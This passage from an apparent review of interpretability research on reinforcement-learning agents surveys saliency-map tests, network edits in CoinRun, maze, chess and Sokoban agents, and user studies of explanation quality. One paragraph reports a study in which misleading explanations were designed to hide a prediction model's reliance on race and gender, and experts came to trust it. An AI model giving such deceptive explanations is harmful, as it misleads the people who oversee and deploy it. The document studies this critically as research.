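Many published explanations make no prediction that an experiment could refute. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, give the example of an agent that supposedly saw a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. It is hard to think of an observation that would show that the agent had understood the diver correctly. They recommend that anyone who interprets a saliency map put the claim in this form:

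*X* is salient ⟹ the agent has learned *R*, resulting in *B*

Here *X* is a set of things in the game that people can name, *R* is something the network represents, and *B* is a pattern of behaviour over many frames.

The main example comes from Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Once the ball has broken a tunnel through the wall, it can reach the bricks at the top. A popular explanation is that agents learn to aim at tunnels, and a saliency map of one frame strongly highlights the gap. In the recommended form, the claim is that if the bricks are salient, the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, and so it moves the paddle to hit the ball towards the tunnel.

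Atrey and colleagues then distinguish three kinds of intervention by what they change:

| Intervention | Pixels | Game state | Concept of interest | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Change | Same | Same | Adding noise to the screen |
| Semantics-preserving | Change | Changes | Same | Reflecting the bricks from left to right |
| Fat-hand | Change | Changes | Changes | Moving the player's character somewhere else |

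Most saliency methods distort the screen. Changing the screen or the game can alter more than the experimenter intended, which in causal statistics is called a fat-hand intervention. On the lava grid, for example, replacing the lava above the agent with floor may also open a shorter route to the goal. If the agent then goes up, it may be responding to the new route rather than to the missing lava.

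Atrey and colleagues think that semantics-preserving changes are best suited to testing claims about objects and strategies. They made these changes with ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets an experimenter set the game state directly and then draws the screen as usual. They trained agents with the A2C algorithm on Breakout and on Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, and computed three types of saliency map for each altered state.

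### Moving the bricks, the score and the enemies

If the Breakout agent recognises tunnels, the highlight should move with the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues shifted the whole brick pattern sideways. The highlight on the tunnel faded when the tunnel moved left and grew stronger when it moved right. The paddle was on the right, so its distance from the tunnel might have explained the change. They therefore moved the ball and paddle to the far left as well, but the original highlight didn't reappear on the tunnel. The highlight had depended on where things were on the screen, and a tunnel in the same position relative to the ball and paddle was not enough to produce it.

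This removes the evidence that the agent aims at tunnels, but doesn't show that the claim is false. Atrey and colleagues measured saliency in the altered states, not where the agent sent the ball. They conclude only that the hypothesis fails for some tunnels. An agent might aim only at tunnels on the side where it usually digs them. A more direct test would count how often the ball enters the tunnel before and after the shift.

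In Amidar, the agent has to cover a series of passages while avoiding enemies. The maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the agent's own character. Since the game is deterministic, the agent might have memorised a route and be using the score to tell how far along it is. Atrey and colleagues tested this by changing the score in four ways:

- They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps.
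- They replaced it with a random number every 5 to 20 steps.
- They fixed it at one value for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and made it fall at every step.

Across 50 runs of each kind, the agent earned less reward, often because it died early, and the size of the drop depended on the change. The highlight on the score followed almost the same course as in a normal game. The four correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one was statistically significant. The score clearly affects how the agent plays, which fits the hypothesis, but the map looks much the same whether the agent is playing well or badly. The fall in reward doesn't confirm the hypothesis either, because a score that falls at every step never occurs in the real game, and the network may simply have been responding badly to an unfamiliar input.

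The last claim was that the agent identifies nearby enemies and so avoids them. Enemies near the agent seemed to light up more on the saliency maps. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between distance and saliency was significant for only two of the five enemies, and those two correlations had opposite signs. One was −0.28, meaning that saliency rose as that enemy came closer. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies closer to the agent or farther away, that correlation shrank to −0.03, and none of the five was significant.

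They conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring what an agent might be doing, but cannot support an explanation without further evidence. Very few of the published claims they reviewed came with an experiment of this kind. Their results cover one type of agent in two games, and the method would work less well for agents with memory, because earlier changes could affect how the agent responds to later ones.

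### Connect Four with hidden colours

Another way to test saliency methods is to build a task in which the right explanation is largely known. Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta (2022), in *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning*, did this with Connect Four, in which two players drop coloured pieces into seven columns and the first to line up four wins. During training, they hid the colours of randomly chosen pieces but still showed which squares were full. Their agents are therefore familiar with partly hidden boards, unlike Atari agents tested with grey patches that they never saw in training.

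They used an agent that had trained with up to half the colours hidden, and ran a tournament between saliency methods. Each turn went as follows:

1. The agent sees the full board and picks its preferred move.
2. A saliency method ranks the pieces by their importance for that move.
3. The program hides the colours of the lower-ranked half.
4. The agent sees this partial board and makes its actual move.

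The opponent was the same agent with a different saliency method, so the methods accounted for any consistent difference in results. Each pairing ran for 1,000 games. DeepSHAP, Guided Backpropagation and a method based on Frank-Wolfe optimisation did best. Plain gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepTaylor were weaker, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, came last.

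Wäldchen and colleagues also collected 500 boards on which the agent was at least 90% sure of a winning move. The agent presumably favoured the move because it would complete a line with three existing pieces, so a good method should rank those three highest. Sampled Shapley values picked out at least two of them on at least 75% of the boards. DeepSHAP, Guided Backpropagation, plain gradients and LRP did much better, although Shapley values have the stronger theoretical basis. Wäldchen and colleagues suspect that the training is partly responsible, because an agent trained with up to all the colours hidden still gave almost random outputs when more than half were missing.

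The two tests give different results for the Frank-Wolfe method. It searches for a small set of pieces that preserves the agent's move, so it does well in the tournament. On the 500 boards, however, it often chose pieces that led the agent to the right move for a different reason. Winning games therefore shows that the selected pieces are enough to prompt good moves, but they may not be the ones the agent used on the full board.

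The known answer may not match what the agent uses, because it comes from the rules of the game and not from the network. An agent could find the winning column through some other pattern that usually accompanies a line of three. Training with hidden colours also produces a different, weaker agent. It won 66% of its games against a search program, while an agent trained on full boards won 94%. The results may not carry over to the stronger agent.

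### Blinding an agent to buzzsaws

Changing the game shows how the agent responds, but not what happens inside the network. To study that, researchers edit the network's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its activations (the numbers it computes from a given input). Image-processing networks usually arrange their activations in channels, which are grids that roughly follow the layout of the screen. A channel may respond to one type of object wherever that object appears.

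In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues edited the weights of an agent that plays CoinRun, a game in which a character jumps over enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin. They used attributions to find which patterns of activation in one layer affected the agent's value estimate, then labelled each pattern by looking at screens that triggered it strongly. One pattern seemed to detect buzzsaws, and another seemed to detect enemies moving left.

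If these labels are right, removing a pattern should make the agent collide with that type of hazard and leave its other abilities intact. Let *v* be the list of numbers that describes the pattern across the layer's channels. Hilton and colleagues multiplied the next layer's weights by

*P* = *I* − *vv*ᵀ / ‖*v*‖²

where *I* is the matrix that leaves everything unchanged. This removes the part of the activations that lies along *v* and keeps the rest. Each pattern turned out to consist almost entirely of one channel, so the edit was nearly the same as disconnecting that channel.

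They then tested each version on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels the agent failed, by cause.

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw pattern removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy pattern removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

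The buzzsaw edit made collisions with buzzsaws about 34 times as common, with no sign of harm elsewhere. This is strong evidence that the pattern helps the agent avoid buzzsaws, because a wrong label would be unlikely to produce such a specific failure.

The result of the enemy edit is a little harder to interpret, because collisions with enemies moving right also became eight times as common, though they stayed below 1%. Enemies can turn round, so the agent may have missed an enemy while it was moving left and hit it after it turned. The edit may also have damaged the detection of enemies in general. The failure rates alone don't show which of these happened.

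The last row shows how often the agent would fail if it couldn't see buzzsaws at all. The edit produced only about 39% of the increase in failures that this blindness would cause. Hilton and colleagues repeated the edit, but couldn't get beyond about 50% without harming other abilities. The network must therefore have other ways to detect buzzsaws. An accurate explanation can say that this pattern helps the agent avoid buzzsaws, but not that it is the agent's whole method of detecting them.

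The analysis also depended on the agent having trained on a huge variety of randomly generated levels. When Hilton and colleagues trained other agents on only 100 levels, two raters judged an average of about 20% of the patterns interpretable, compared with about 84% for agents trained on 100,000 levels. The ratings were subjective, and the raters could sometimes guess which agent they were looking at. Still, the result suggests that this method would be hard to apply to agents like those that learned a single lava layout, whose reasons someone might most want to check.

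### Moving a goal inside a maze network

Removing a signal tests whether the network depends on it. Researchers can also write a false signal into the network and see whether the agent acts on it. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) did this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* with an agent that had learned to find cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When it is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

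They inspected 128 channels about halfway through the network and found 11 whose activations seemed to mark the position of the cheese. To test this, they replaced those activations with the ones the network had computed for a different maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, the swap should have no effect when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. They measured the effect at the square where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the corner. Over 200 mazes, the swap changed the agent's most likely action there in 40% of cases when the cheese was in different places in the two mazes, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

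The difference supports the label, and the 11% suggests that the channels also carry other information. The agent may need to make the same turn for two different cheese positions, so the 40% doesn't mean that the label is right only 40% of the time.

Mini and colleagues set a single activation out of 32,768 to a high value, and the agent often went to the corresponding place in the maze, ignoring the cheese. The edit worked best for places near the usual route to the top right corner. They measured its effect as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the path to the chosen square. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one activation and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels.

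Moving the actual cheese to the chosen square worked even better. Mini and colleagues infer that the network also finds cheese through mechanisms they didn't identify.

Adding a quantity to a network's activations doesn't always have the opposite effect of subtracting it. Mini and colleagues ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese and took the difference between the two sets of activations. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A similar difference for the top right corner made the agent more likely to go there when added, but not less likely when subtracted. If the cheese difference set how much the agent wants cheese, adding it should also have had an effect, unless the agent already pursued the cheese as strongly as it could. The experiments support only the claim that subtracting the difference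 weakens the pursuit.

### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a separate search through future positions. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied its policy network alone, which chooses a move from the current board without that search, to find out whether it looks ahead to its own later moves or relies only on rules of thumb about the present position.

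From 900,000 puzzles, the experiment used the roughly 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker network did not. Each puzzle has a single best line of play, in which Leela makes the first move, its opponent replies, and Leela makes the third move. If Leela looks ahead, information about the third move should affect its choice of the first.

Their main test was activation patching:

1. Run the network on the puzzle and record the probability of the correct first move.
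2. Make a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that strongly affects Leela's choice but barely affects the weaker network's. Run the network on this altered board.
3. Run the network on the original puzzle again, but replace the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered board.
4. Measure how far the log odds of the correct move fall. For a probability *p*, the log odds are log(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

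In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential square in each puzzle, excluding this one, the altered square and the square where the first move lands, gave an average reduction of only 0.55.

Jenner and colleagues also found a connection that seemed to carry information from the third move's square back to the first move's. The network has about 1.5 million of these connections, called attention entries, for each board. Setting this one to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, and had a much larger effect than zeroing the other 4,095 entries in its group together. The reduction was smaller in most puzzles, so this connection is sometimes crucial but is not the whole mechanism.

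Finally, they trained a probe, a simple model that predicts a particular fact from a network's activations. It predicted the square where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. The probe alone would be weak evidence, because a network can contain information it never uses, but the patching results show that this network does use information stored on that square.

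The evidence covers a narrow set of positions. The filtering favoured puzzles in which the player sacrifices a piece, and the effects were weaker where the first two moves landed on different squares. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position or that it compares several lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) found effects from the fifth and even the seventh move, but the size of these effects depended heavily on the type of puzzle. The attention connections that mattered most in one type of puzzle mattered less in others.

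### A real mechanism that loses the vote

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, show that Leela often does not play the move it finds by looking ahead. They read off the move that the network would choose at an intermediate layer if the remaining layers contributed nothing. In many puzzles, this was the winning move, but the network's final output was a different one. Using nearly the same filters as before, they found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved.

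Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles and found the same patterns, with somewhat smaller effects. A probe still predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, and the attention connection still mattered. The network had the necessary information, and look-ahead still raised the probability of the right move, but something later in the network outweighed this effect.

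The forgotten moves were mostly aggressive. About 87% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in 68% Leela chose a quiet move instead. This suggested that the late layers favour safe play. To test that, Sandmann and colleagues changed the activations in layer 13 so that the network put less weight on the opponent's threats. This recovered the right move in 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share that Leela solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, while random changes of the same size had much less effect.

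This is good evidence that a preference for safety is part of the cause. But with the edit, Leela also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before, so the edit did more than stop the late layers from overriding a solution. It also made Leela fail 129 puzzles it had solved before. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know exactly how the network implements the preference.

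Their main result shows that an explanation can correctly identify a mechanism and still fail to predict what the policy does. "Leela works out the winning line" can accurately describe a computation inside the network, but someone who relied on it to predict the move would be wrong in thousands of puzzles.

### Editing plans in Sokoban

Some of the most detailed studies of this kind use Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agents learned from reward alone, without a built-in model of the game. Each agent's network repeats its computation several times before each move.

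Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to read from the network, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which it will next push a box off it, or "never" in either case. Drawn as arrows on the board, the answers formed connected routes from boxes to targets, which looked like plans. When the agent had to wait five steps before its first move, the arrows became better predictions of what it would do.

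To test whether the agent acts on these plans, they built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They edited the activations to represent "never" on squares along the short route, and added an arrow at the start of the long one. An edit counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size with random probes.

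| Edit | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random edits were surprisingly successful, but their success varied widely. In the third layer, at least one of the five random probes must have sent the agent the long way in more than half of the levels. Perhaps disturbing the squares on the short route is sometimes enough to make the agent avoid it, whatever the disturbance represents. The evidence for plans is therefore the gap between the trained and random probes, which is large in most cases but much smaller for boxes in the first layer. Bush and colleagues made the 200 levels of each type by rotating and reflecting 25 originals, so the levels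 are less varied than their number suggests.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) had already found that edits made with a box-direction probe strongly affected a similar agent's moves, while edits made with other probes had less effect. When the researchers imposed a poor plan and then stopped editing, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it. This makes sense if the network keeps revising its plan, but it also means the effect of an edit at one step may not predict the agent's behavior for the rest of an episode.

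Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went through all 96 channels of the 2024 network by hand. They found that many of them directly represent a future move in one direction, and called these "path channels". A high activation on a square in a "right" channel, for example, means that the agent will push a box right from there. They then edited the network in 10,000 game steps and counted how often the agent switched to the intended action:

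| What they edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Channels for the next action | 98.9–99.7% |
| Channels for box movement | 86.3% |
| Probe for box movement | 82.5% |
| Channels for agent movement | 53.2% |
| Probe for agent movement | 20.7% |

The channels beat the probes in both comparisons. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan. The channels that pass the next action to the output score highest, but their scores are the weakest evidence of planning, because changing a signal close to the output will almost always change the action.

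In another test, they erased what selected channels had stored from earlier steps. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 percentage points, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5. Since the path channels might matter more only because there are more of them, they also erased random sets of 37 path channels, and the share still fell by 41.3 points.

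Taufeeque and colleagues then examined the weights that connect these channels. Some weights extend a route one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Others make competing directions suppress each other until only one stays active. When the researchers removed the suppressing connections between two directions, both routes stayed active. When they strengthened the route-extending weights by a factor of 1.4, the agent solved a 40 by 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 by 10 boards. An explanation that correctly predicts how to extend an agent's abilities probably describes something real in the network.

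Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the agent usually takes the shorter of two routes because that route connects to the target first. The path channels don't represent length at all. The researchers used this knowledge to make the agent take the longer route in one level. Because the agent loses 0.1 points per step, one would expect it to compare the lengths of the routes and choose the shorter one. That explanation predicts the agent's choice correctly in normal levels, but not in the level where it took the longer route.

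They found the same kinds of connections in four other networks they had trained separately, though 21 of the original network's channels still have no label. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), which is about AI agents that do research, splits "the agent plans" into several claims, including that the network represents more than the next action, that it revises a plan when a route is blocked, and that it extends several partial plans in parallel. The edits by Bush and colleagues are strong evidence that plans affect actions, but their evidence for revision and parallel search consists mostly of examples.

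### What a successful edit proves

An edit that changes behaviour as predicted shows that the edited part can influence the behaviour in the situations tested and at the size of edit used. This is much stronger evidence than a heat map or an agreement score can provide. But it doesn't prove that the part is the only cause, or that it works the same way without the edit.

An edit to a network, like a change to the game, can be fat-handed, with side effects that lead to wrong conclusions. Writing a very large number into a channel may disturb many later computations, and the agent may then turn left for reasons unrelated to the channel's label. Random edits of the same size are a useful check, as in the Sokoban and chess experiments. Copying activations from another real input, as in the maze experiment, keeps each number within its normal range, though the combination may still be new to the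 network. Researchers should also report what else changed. Without the failure rates for other hazards, readers couldn't tell whether an agent had become blind to buzzsaws or worse at the game overall.

An edit can also leave behavior unchanged because a second mechanism has the same effect. If an agent has two lava detectors and turns away when either one responds, disabling only one changes nothing. An edit that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that a part doesn't matter. Even when an edit does change behavior, another mechanism may account for much of that behavior, as both the CoinRun and maze studies found. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this kind of research, lists such incomplete explanations among the field's main limitations.

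The best way to detect a mechanism that an explanation has missed is to make the same change in the game as in the network and compare the effects. Hilton and colleagues made the buzzsaws invisible, and Mini and colleagues moved the cheese. Both comparisons gave a rough estimate of how much the explanation left out. Very few explanations of policies include such an estimate. The comparison isn't always possible, because no change to a Sokoban level removes the agent's plan and leaves everything else the same.

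These results may not hold for a different network or in different conditions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that an edit that steers one model may fail on another. Similarly, evidence that a channel controls an agent's moves on ordinary levels does not establish that it controls them on unfamiliar ones.

The work is also slow. Researchers looked through 128 channels for the maze network and 96 for the Sokoban network, and Jenner and colleagues identified 78 of Leela's 360 attention heads from their responses to random positions. *Interpretability in Action* (2024), a study of an agent that plays Minecraft, points out that to study one behaviour, researchers have to recreate the environment and the actions that led up to it, while someone studying a language model can often just write a prompt. The most complete accounts so far concern agents in small, fully visible games, where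 researchers can build a level to test almost any claim.

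## What user studies can and cannot show about accuracy

An explanation that passes an experiment on the network must also make sense to people. Researchers test this with user studies, in which people see explanations and then rate them or answer questions about the agent. Jacovi and Goldberg warned against treating good results as evidence of accuracy, and *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) likewise holds that user studies can assess plausibility but not faithfulness. That seems right for ratings, but researchers can sometimes learn more from questions that have a correct answer.

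### Guessing an agent's goal

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, asked 100 people to work out what an agent was trying to do. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward:

- Eat dots: 1 point for each dot.
- Eat energy pills and ghosts: 1 point for each pill, and 1 for each ghost eaten while it is blue.
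- Survive: half a point for every step alive.
- Lose a life: minus half a point for every step alive, so the agent does best by dying quickly.

Participants saw a moment from the game and an explanation of one agent's decision there, then picked the agent's goal from the list. The explanation was one of four kinds: a video of what the agent did from a similar moment during training, a text and chart of the rewards it expected over the next 40 steps, a sentence describing its next action, or a saliency map made with SARFA, which looks for changes specific to the chosen action. Each person answered four questions per method, giving 400 answers per method. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

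| Explanation | Correct goal | Answers given with confidence | Correct among those | Self-rated understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

Only the video helped people identify all four goals. With the reward forecast, people were right 50.5% of the time about the agent that tries to lose a life, the only one that expects negative rewards, but they were close to chance on the other three. With the sentence about the next action, they were right 46.5% of the time about the agent that tries to survive. However, they chose "survive" in 36% of all their answers to these sentences, so part of that score reflects a preference for that answer.

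Confidence was a poor guide to correctness. With the saliency map, people felt confident or very confident about nearly half their answers but did no better than chance on them. With the next-action sentence, only 21% of the answers marked "very confident" were right. People also thought they understood the agent's goal about as well from the next-action sentence as from the video, although they were right far less often with the sentence. The reward forecast came second for correct answers but last for confidence, ease and understanding, so a researcher who relied on ratings would have discarded it.

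For all four goals, the most popular answer with the saliency map was wrong. When the agent was trying to lose a life, 37 of 100 answers were that it was eating dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that a saliency map works only if people and the network associate the same features with the same goal. Otherwise people will tend to make the same mistake. For example, a highlighted ghost could belong to an agent that hunts ghosts, flees from them or tries to get caught by one, and the map doesn't indicate which. The result is weaker evidence of a consistent error than it may seem, because if everyone had guessed at random, a wrong answer would have been the most popular for all four goals about a third of the time.

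None of this shows that the saliency maps were inaccurate. People scored close to chance even with the next-action sentence, which is true because it reports what the policy is about to do. Going left is compatible with all four goals. SARFA also explains a single action, and the study did not check whether its maps did that correctly. Similarly, the video's high score doesn't make it an accurate account of causes, because the video shows how the agent really behaved in a similar situation without giving a reason for the present action.

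The study supports the practical claim that people who want to know an agent's goal will probably learn more from watching it play than from a saliency map. But Towers had helped to develop both of the leading methods, the survey had no attention checks after the introduction, and some participants said they were confused. Towers and colleagues say that people in two other studies also did poorly despite high confidence. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) asked people to rank an agent's reward components by priority, and the user study of GANterfactual-RL asked which reward sources mattered most to an agent.

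### Explanations with nothing in them

Researchers can also check ratings by including a placebo explanation, which has the form of an explanation but contains no information about the system. If people rate it as highly as a real one, their ratings probably do not distinguish accurate explanations from inaccurate ones.

The idea of a placebo explanation comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), in which an experimenter asked people at a photocopier to let them copy some pages first. According to the news site Silicon Canals, 60% agreed to a small request when given no reason, 93% when the reason was "because I have to make copies", and 94% when the experimenter claimed to be in a rush. The empty reason made no difference when the request was large. Eiband, Buschek and Krémer tested the idea in software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations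 on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). People trusted their nutrition app about as much with placebo explanations as with real ones, but the study had only 30 people in three groups, too few to establish that the two were equal.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, ran a larger test with chess lessons. Online participants practised on up to ten puzzles about two tactics, forks and pins. After a wrong move, the program recommended a better one. One group got no explanation of the recommendation. A second group got a placebo such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third got an informative explanation such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Everyone then did up to five test puzzles without help and filled in a survey. The researchers had five hypotheses:

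| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| Placebo explanations satisfy people more than none | Not supported |
| Placebo and informative explanations satisfy people about equally | Supported: no significant difference |
| Informative explanations improve test scores more than none | Not supported, though close |
| Informative explanations improve test scores more than placebos | Supported |
| People see informative explanations as having more explanatory power | Not supported |

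The survey detected no difference in satisfaction between any of the groups, even though their test scores differed. With roughly 30 people per group, this is weak evidence that the groups were equally satisfied. The test scores are also questionable, because Shymanski and colleagues dropped every attempt that was unfinished, took over five minutes or contained more than ten mistakes. This cut the number of test attempts from 371 to 208 and may have removed many of the people the explanations had not helped.

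The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves, for puzzles with known solutions. The study therefore tests whether the survey works as a measure and doesn't show whether any method explains a policy accurately.

The same team got firmer results in *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), where 189 people learned to choose the best age for claiming US retirement benefits. On the test, people who had seen informative explanations missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 2.87 for no explanation and 3.05 for placebos. Satisfaction with the program differed by less than half a point on a seven-point scale between the placebo and informative groups, according to an equivalence test, which checks whether two averages are close enough to treat as the same. For the other two ratings, the tests found neither a difference nor equivalence. People who made smaller errors also gave higher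 ratings to the practice session and to the explanations' power, so these ratings may partly measure how well people think they did.

Empty or unfaithful explanations don't always persuade people. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, finds that only about half of the papers comparing explanations with none or with placebos report a gain in trust. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, found that fewer people followed an AI's predictions about the Eurovision Song Contest when it gave convincing but unfaithful explanations than when it gave none.

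An explanation designed to hide a fault is more worrying. In *How do I fool you?* (2019), 41 experts in law and criminal justice judged whether they would trust a prediction model enough to deploy it. They found the model untrustworthy when they saw how it worked, but two misleading explanations led people to trust it. Their trust depended mainly on whether race and gender appeared in the explanation.

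### Setting the accuracy in advance

In most user studies, nobody knows how accurate the explanations are. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided this problem by inventing both the AI and its explanations. Their 200 participants saw wavy curves, each with a peak or a valley hidden at a random place. The simulated AI assigned a curve to class A if it hid a peak and class B if it hid a valley. A heat map showed where the hidden feature was, but not whether it was a peak or a valley. For three of the four groups, the researchers shifted the heat map sideways so that it only partly covered the right place. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more. Guessing would score 50%.

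| Overlap with the right place | Correct predictions | People who could describe the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Participants' predictions got worse as the explanations became less accurate, so prediction tests can detect inaccuracy, but only roughly. The comparison between 100% and 85% accuracy was inconclusive, and lowering accuracy from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference. Many people stayed close to chance even with a perfect heat map. Of the 23 who scored at least 80% with one, only 12 could describe the rule. A low score is therefore weak evidence against an explanation, and someone who scores high may still have misunderstood the AI.

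People's ratings of their own understanding fell much less than their performance did. With a perfect heat map, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, and 37% still agreed at 55% overlap, where predictions were barely better than guesses. Ratings correlated with performance only in the group with perfect heat maps (0.28 to 0.43). In the other groups, the correlations were mostly near zero. Someone using a real explanation method usually can't know which of these groups they resemble.

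The simulated AI was always right about the curves, so an explanation that was true of the AI was also true of the task. The study could not cover cases like the memorising agent on the lava grid, where "it avoids the lava" is good advice for the task but a false description of the policy.

### Saliency maps and reward bars in a strategy game

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, worked with a real policy and tried to keep its explanations "sound", meaning not approximated or simplified. Their agent played a small strategy game they built for the study. Each turn, it had to attack one quarter of the map, and it earned points for damaging enemies and lost points for damaging friends.

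The agent used reward decomposition with six types of reward, and the researchers displayed these as bars for each possible action. They also made saliency maps for each bar by altering objects in the game, such as turning a friend into an enemy, and recording how much the bar's value changed. The 124 participants were students with no training in computer science or AI. One group saw the bars, one the maps, one both and one neither. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's target, then saw what the agent did and any explanation their group received. Afterwards they described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers graded the descriptions.

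People who saw both kinds of explanation gave significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither. The bars had a significant effect, while the effect of the maps fell just short of significance. No group's predictions improved over time, and the group that predicted best changed from one decision to the next. At three decisions, the people with both explanations predicted worst and those with neither predicted best. The group with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. The accuracy of the explanations had not changed, yet they improved people's descriptions and sometimes coincided with worse predictions.

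Eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed that the agent oddly expected heavy penalties for damaging its friends even when it was attacking an enemy. The researchers traced this to the training algorithm. During training, the agent sometimes acted at random and hit its friends, and its value estimates still included the risk of such accidents after the random actions had stopped. The bars accurately displayed these mistaken estimates and led a few non-experts to a real fault in the agent, which is better evidence for the bars than the average grade.

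The grading may have favoured the bars. Graders gave a quarter of the marks for mentioning that the agent tries to maximise its score, and some participants may have repeated this from the introduction, which described the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score. The introduction also misleadingly described saliency maps as "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall". The network takes in the whole game map at once, and the saliency maps measured how its estimates changed when objects were altered.

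### Predicting actions, finding faults and working as a team

In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that researchers should measure what people can do with an explanation as well as what they think of it. To test whether an explanation helps with debugging, they suggest asking people to predict the agent's next action, next sub-goal or overall goal, or to choose a change to the situation that would alter its action. When people work alongside an agent, researchers can record the team's score or count how often the person and the agent get in each other's way. The time people take is easy to record in both settings, but it varies a great deal for reasons unrelated to the explanation.

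Each measure can test only some explanations. A prediction task is pointless if the explanation names the next action, and a counterfactual explanation would give away the answer to a question about what must change. Predicting one action also reveals little about a policy that takes thousands, and it may be easy without help. Gyevnar and Towers therefore recommend including a group that gets no explanation. In Anderson and colleagues' study, at least three quarters of the people without explanations predicted the agent correctly at four of the 14 decisions.

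People don't always prefer the explanations that best help them predict what an agent will do. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, had 29 people predict agents' next actions in a simulated search-and-rescue task. A language model wrote some explanations from a decision tree that copied the agent and others from samples of the agent's states and actions. The odds of a correct prediction were about 14 times as high with the tree-based explanations, yet people showed no significant preference for them. In interviews, some admitted that the other kind didn't fit the agent's strategy but still liked it as much or more. Participants also couldn't reliably spot false statements. Zhang and colleagues concede that even the tree-based explanations may not describe how the agent really decides, so correct predictions don't prove that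 an explanation is faithful.

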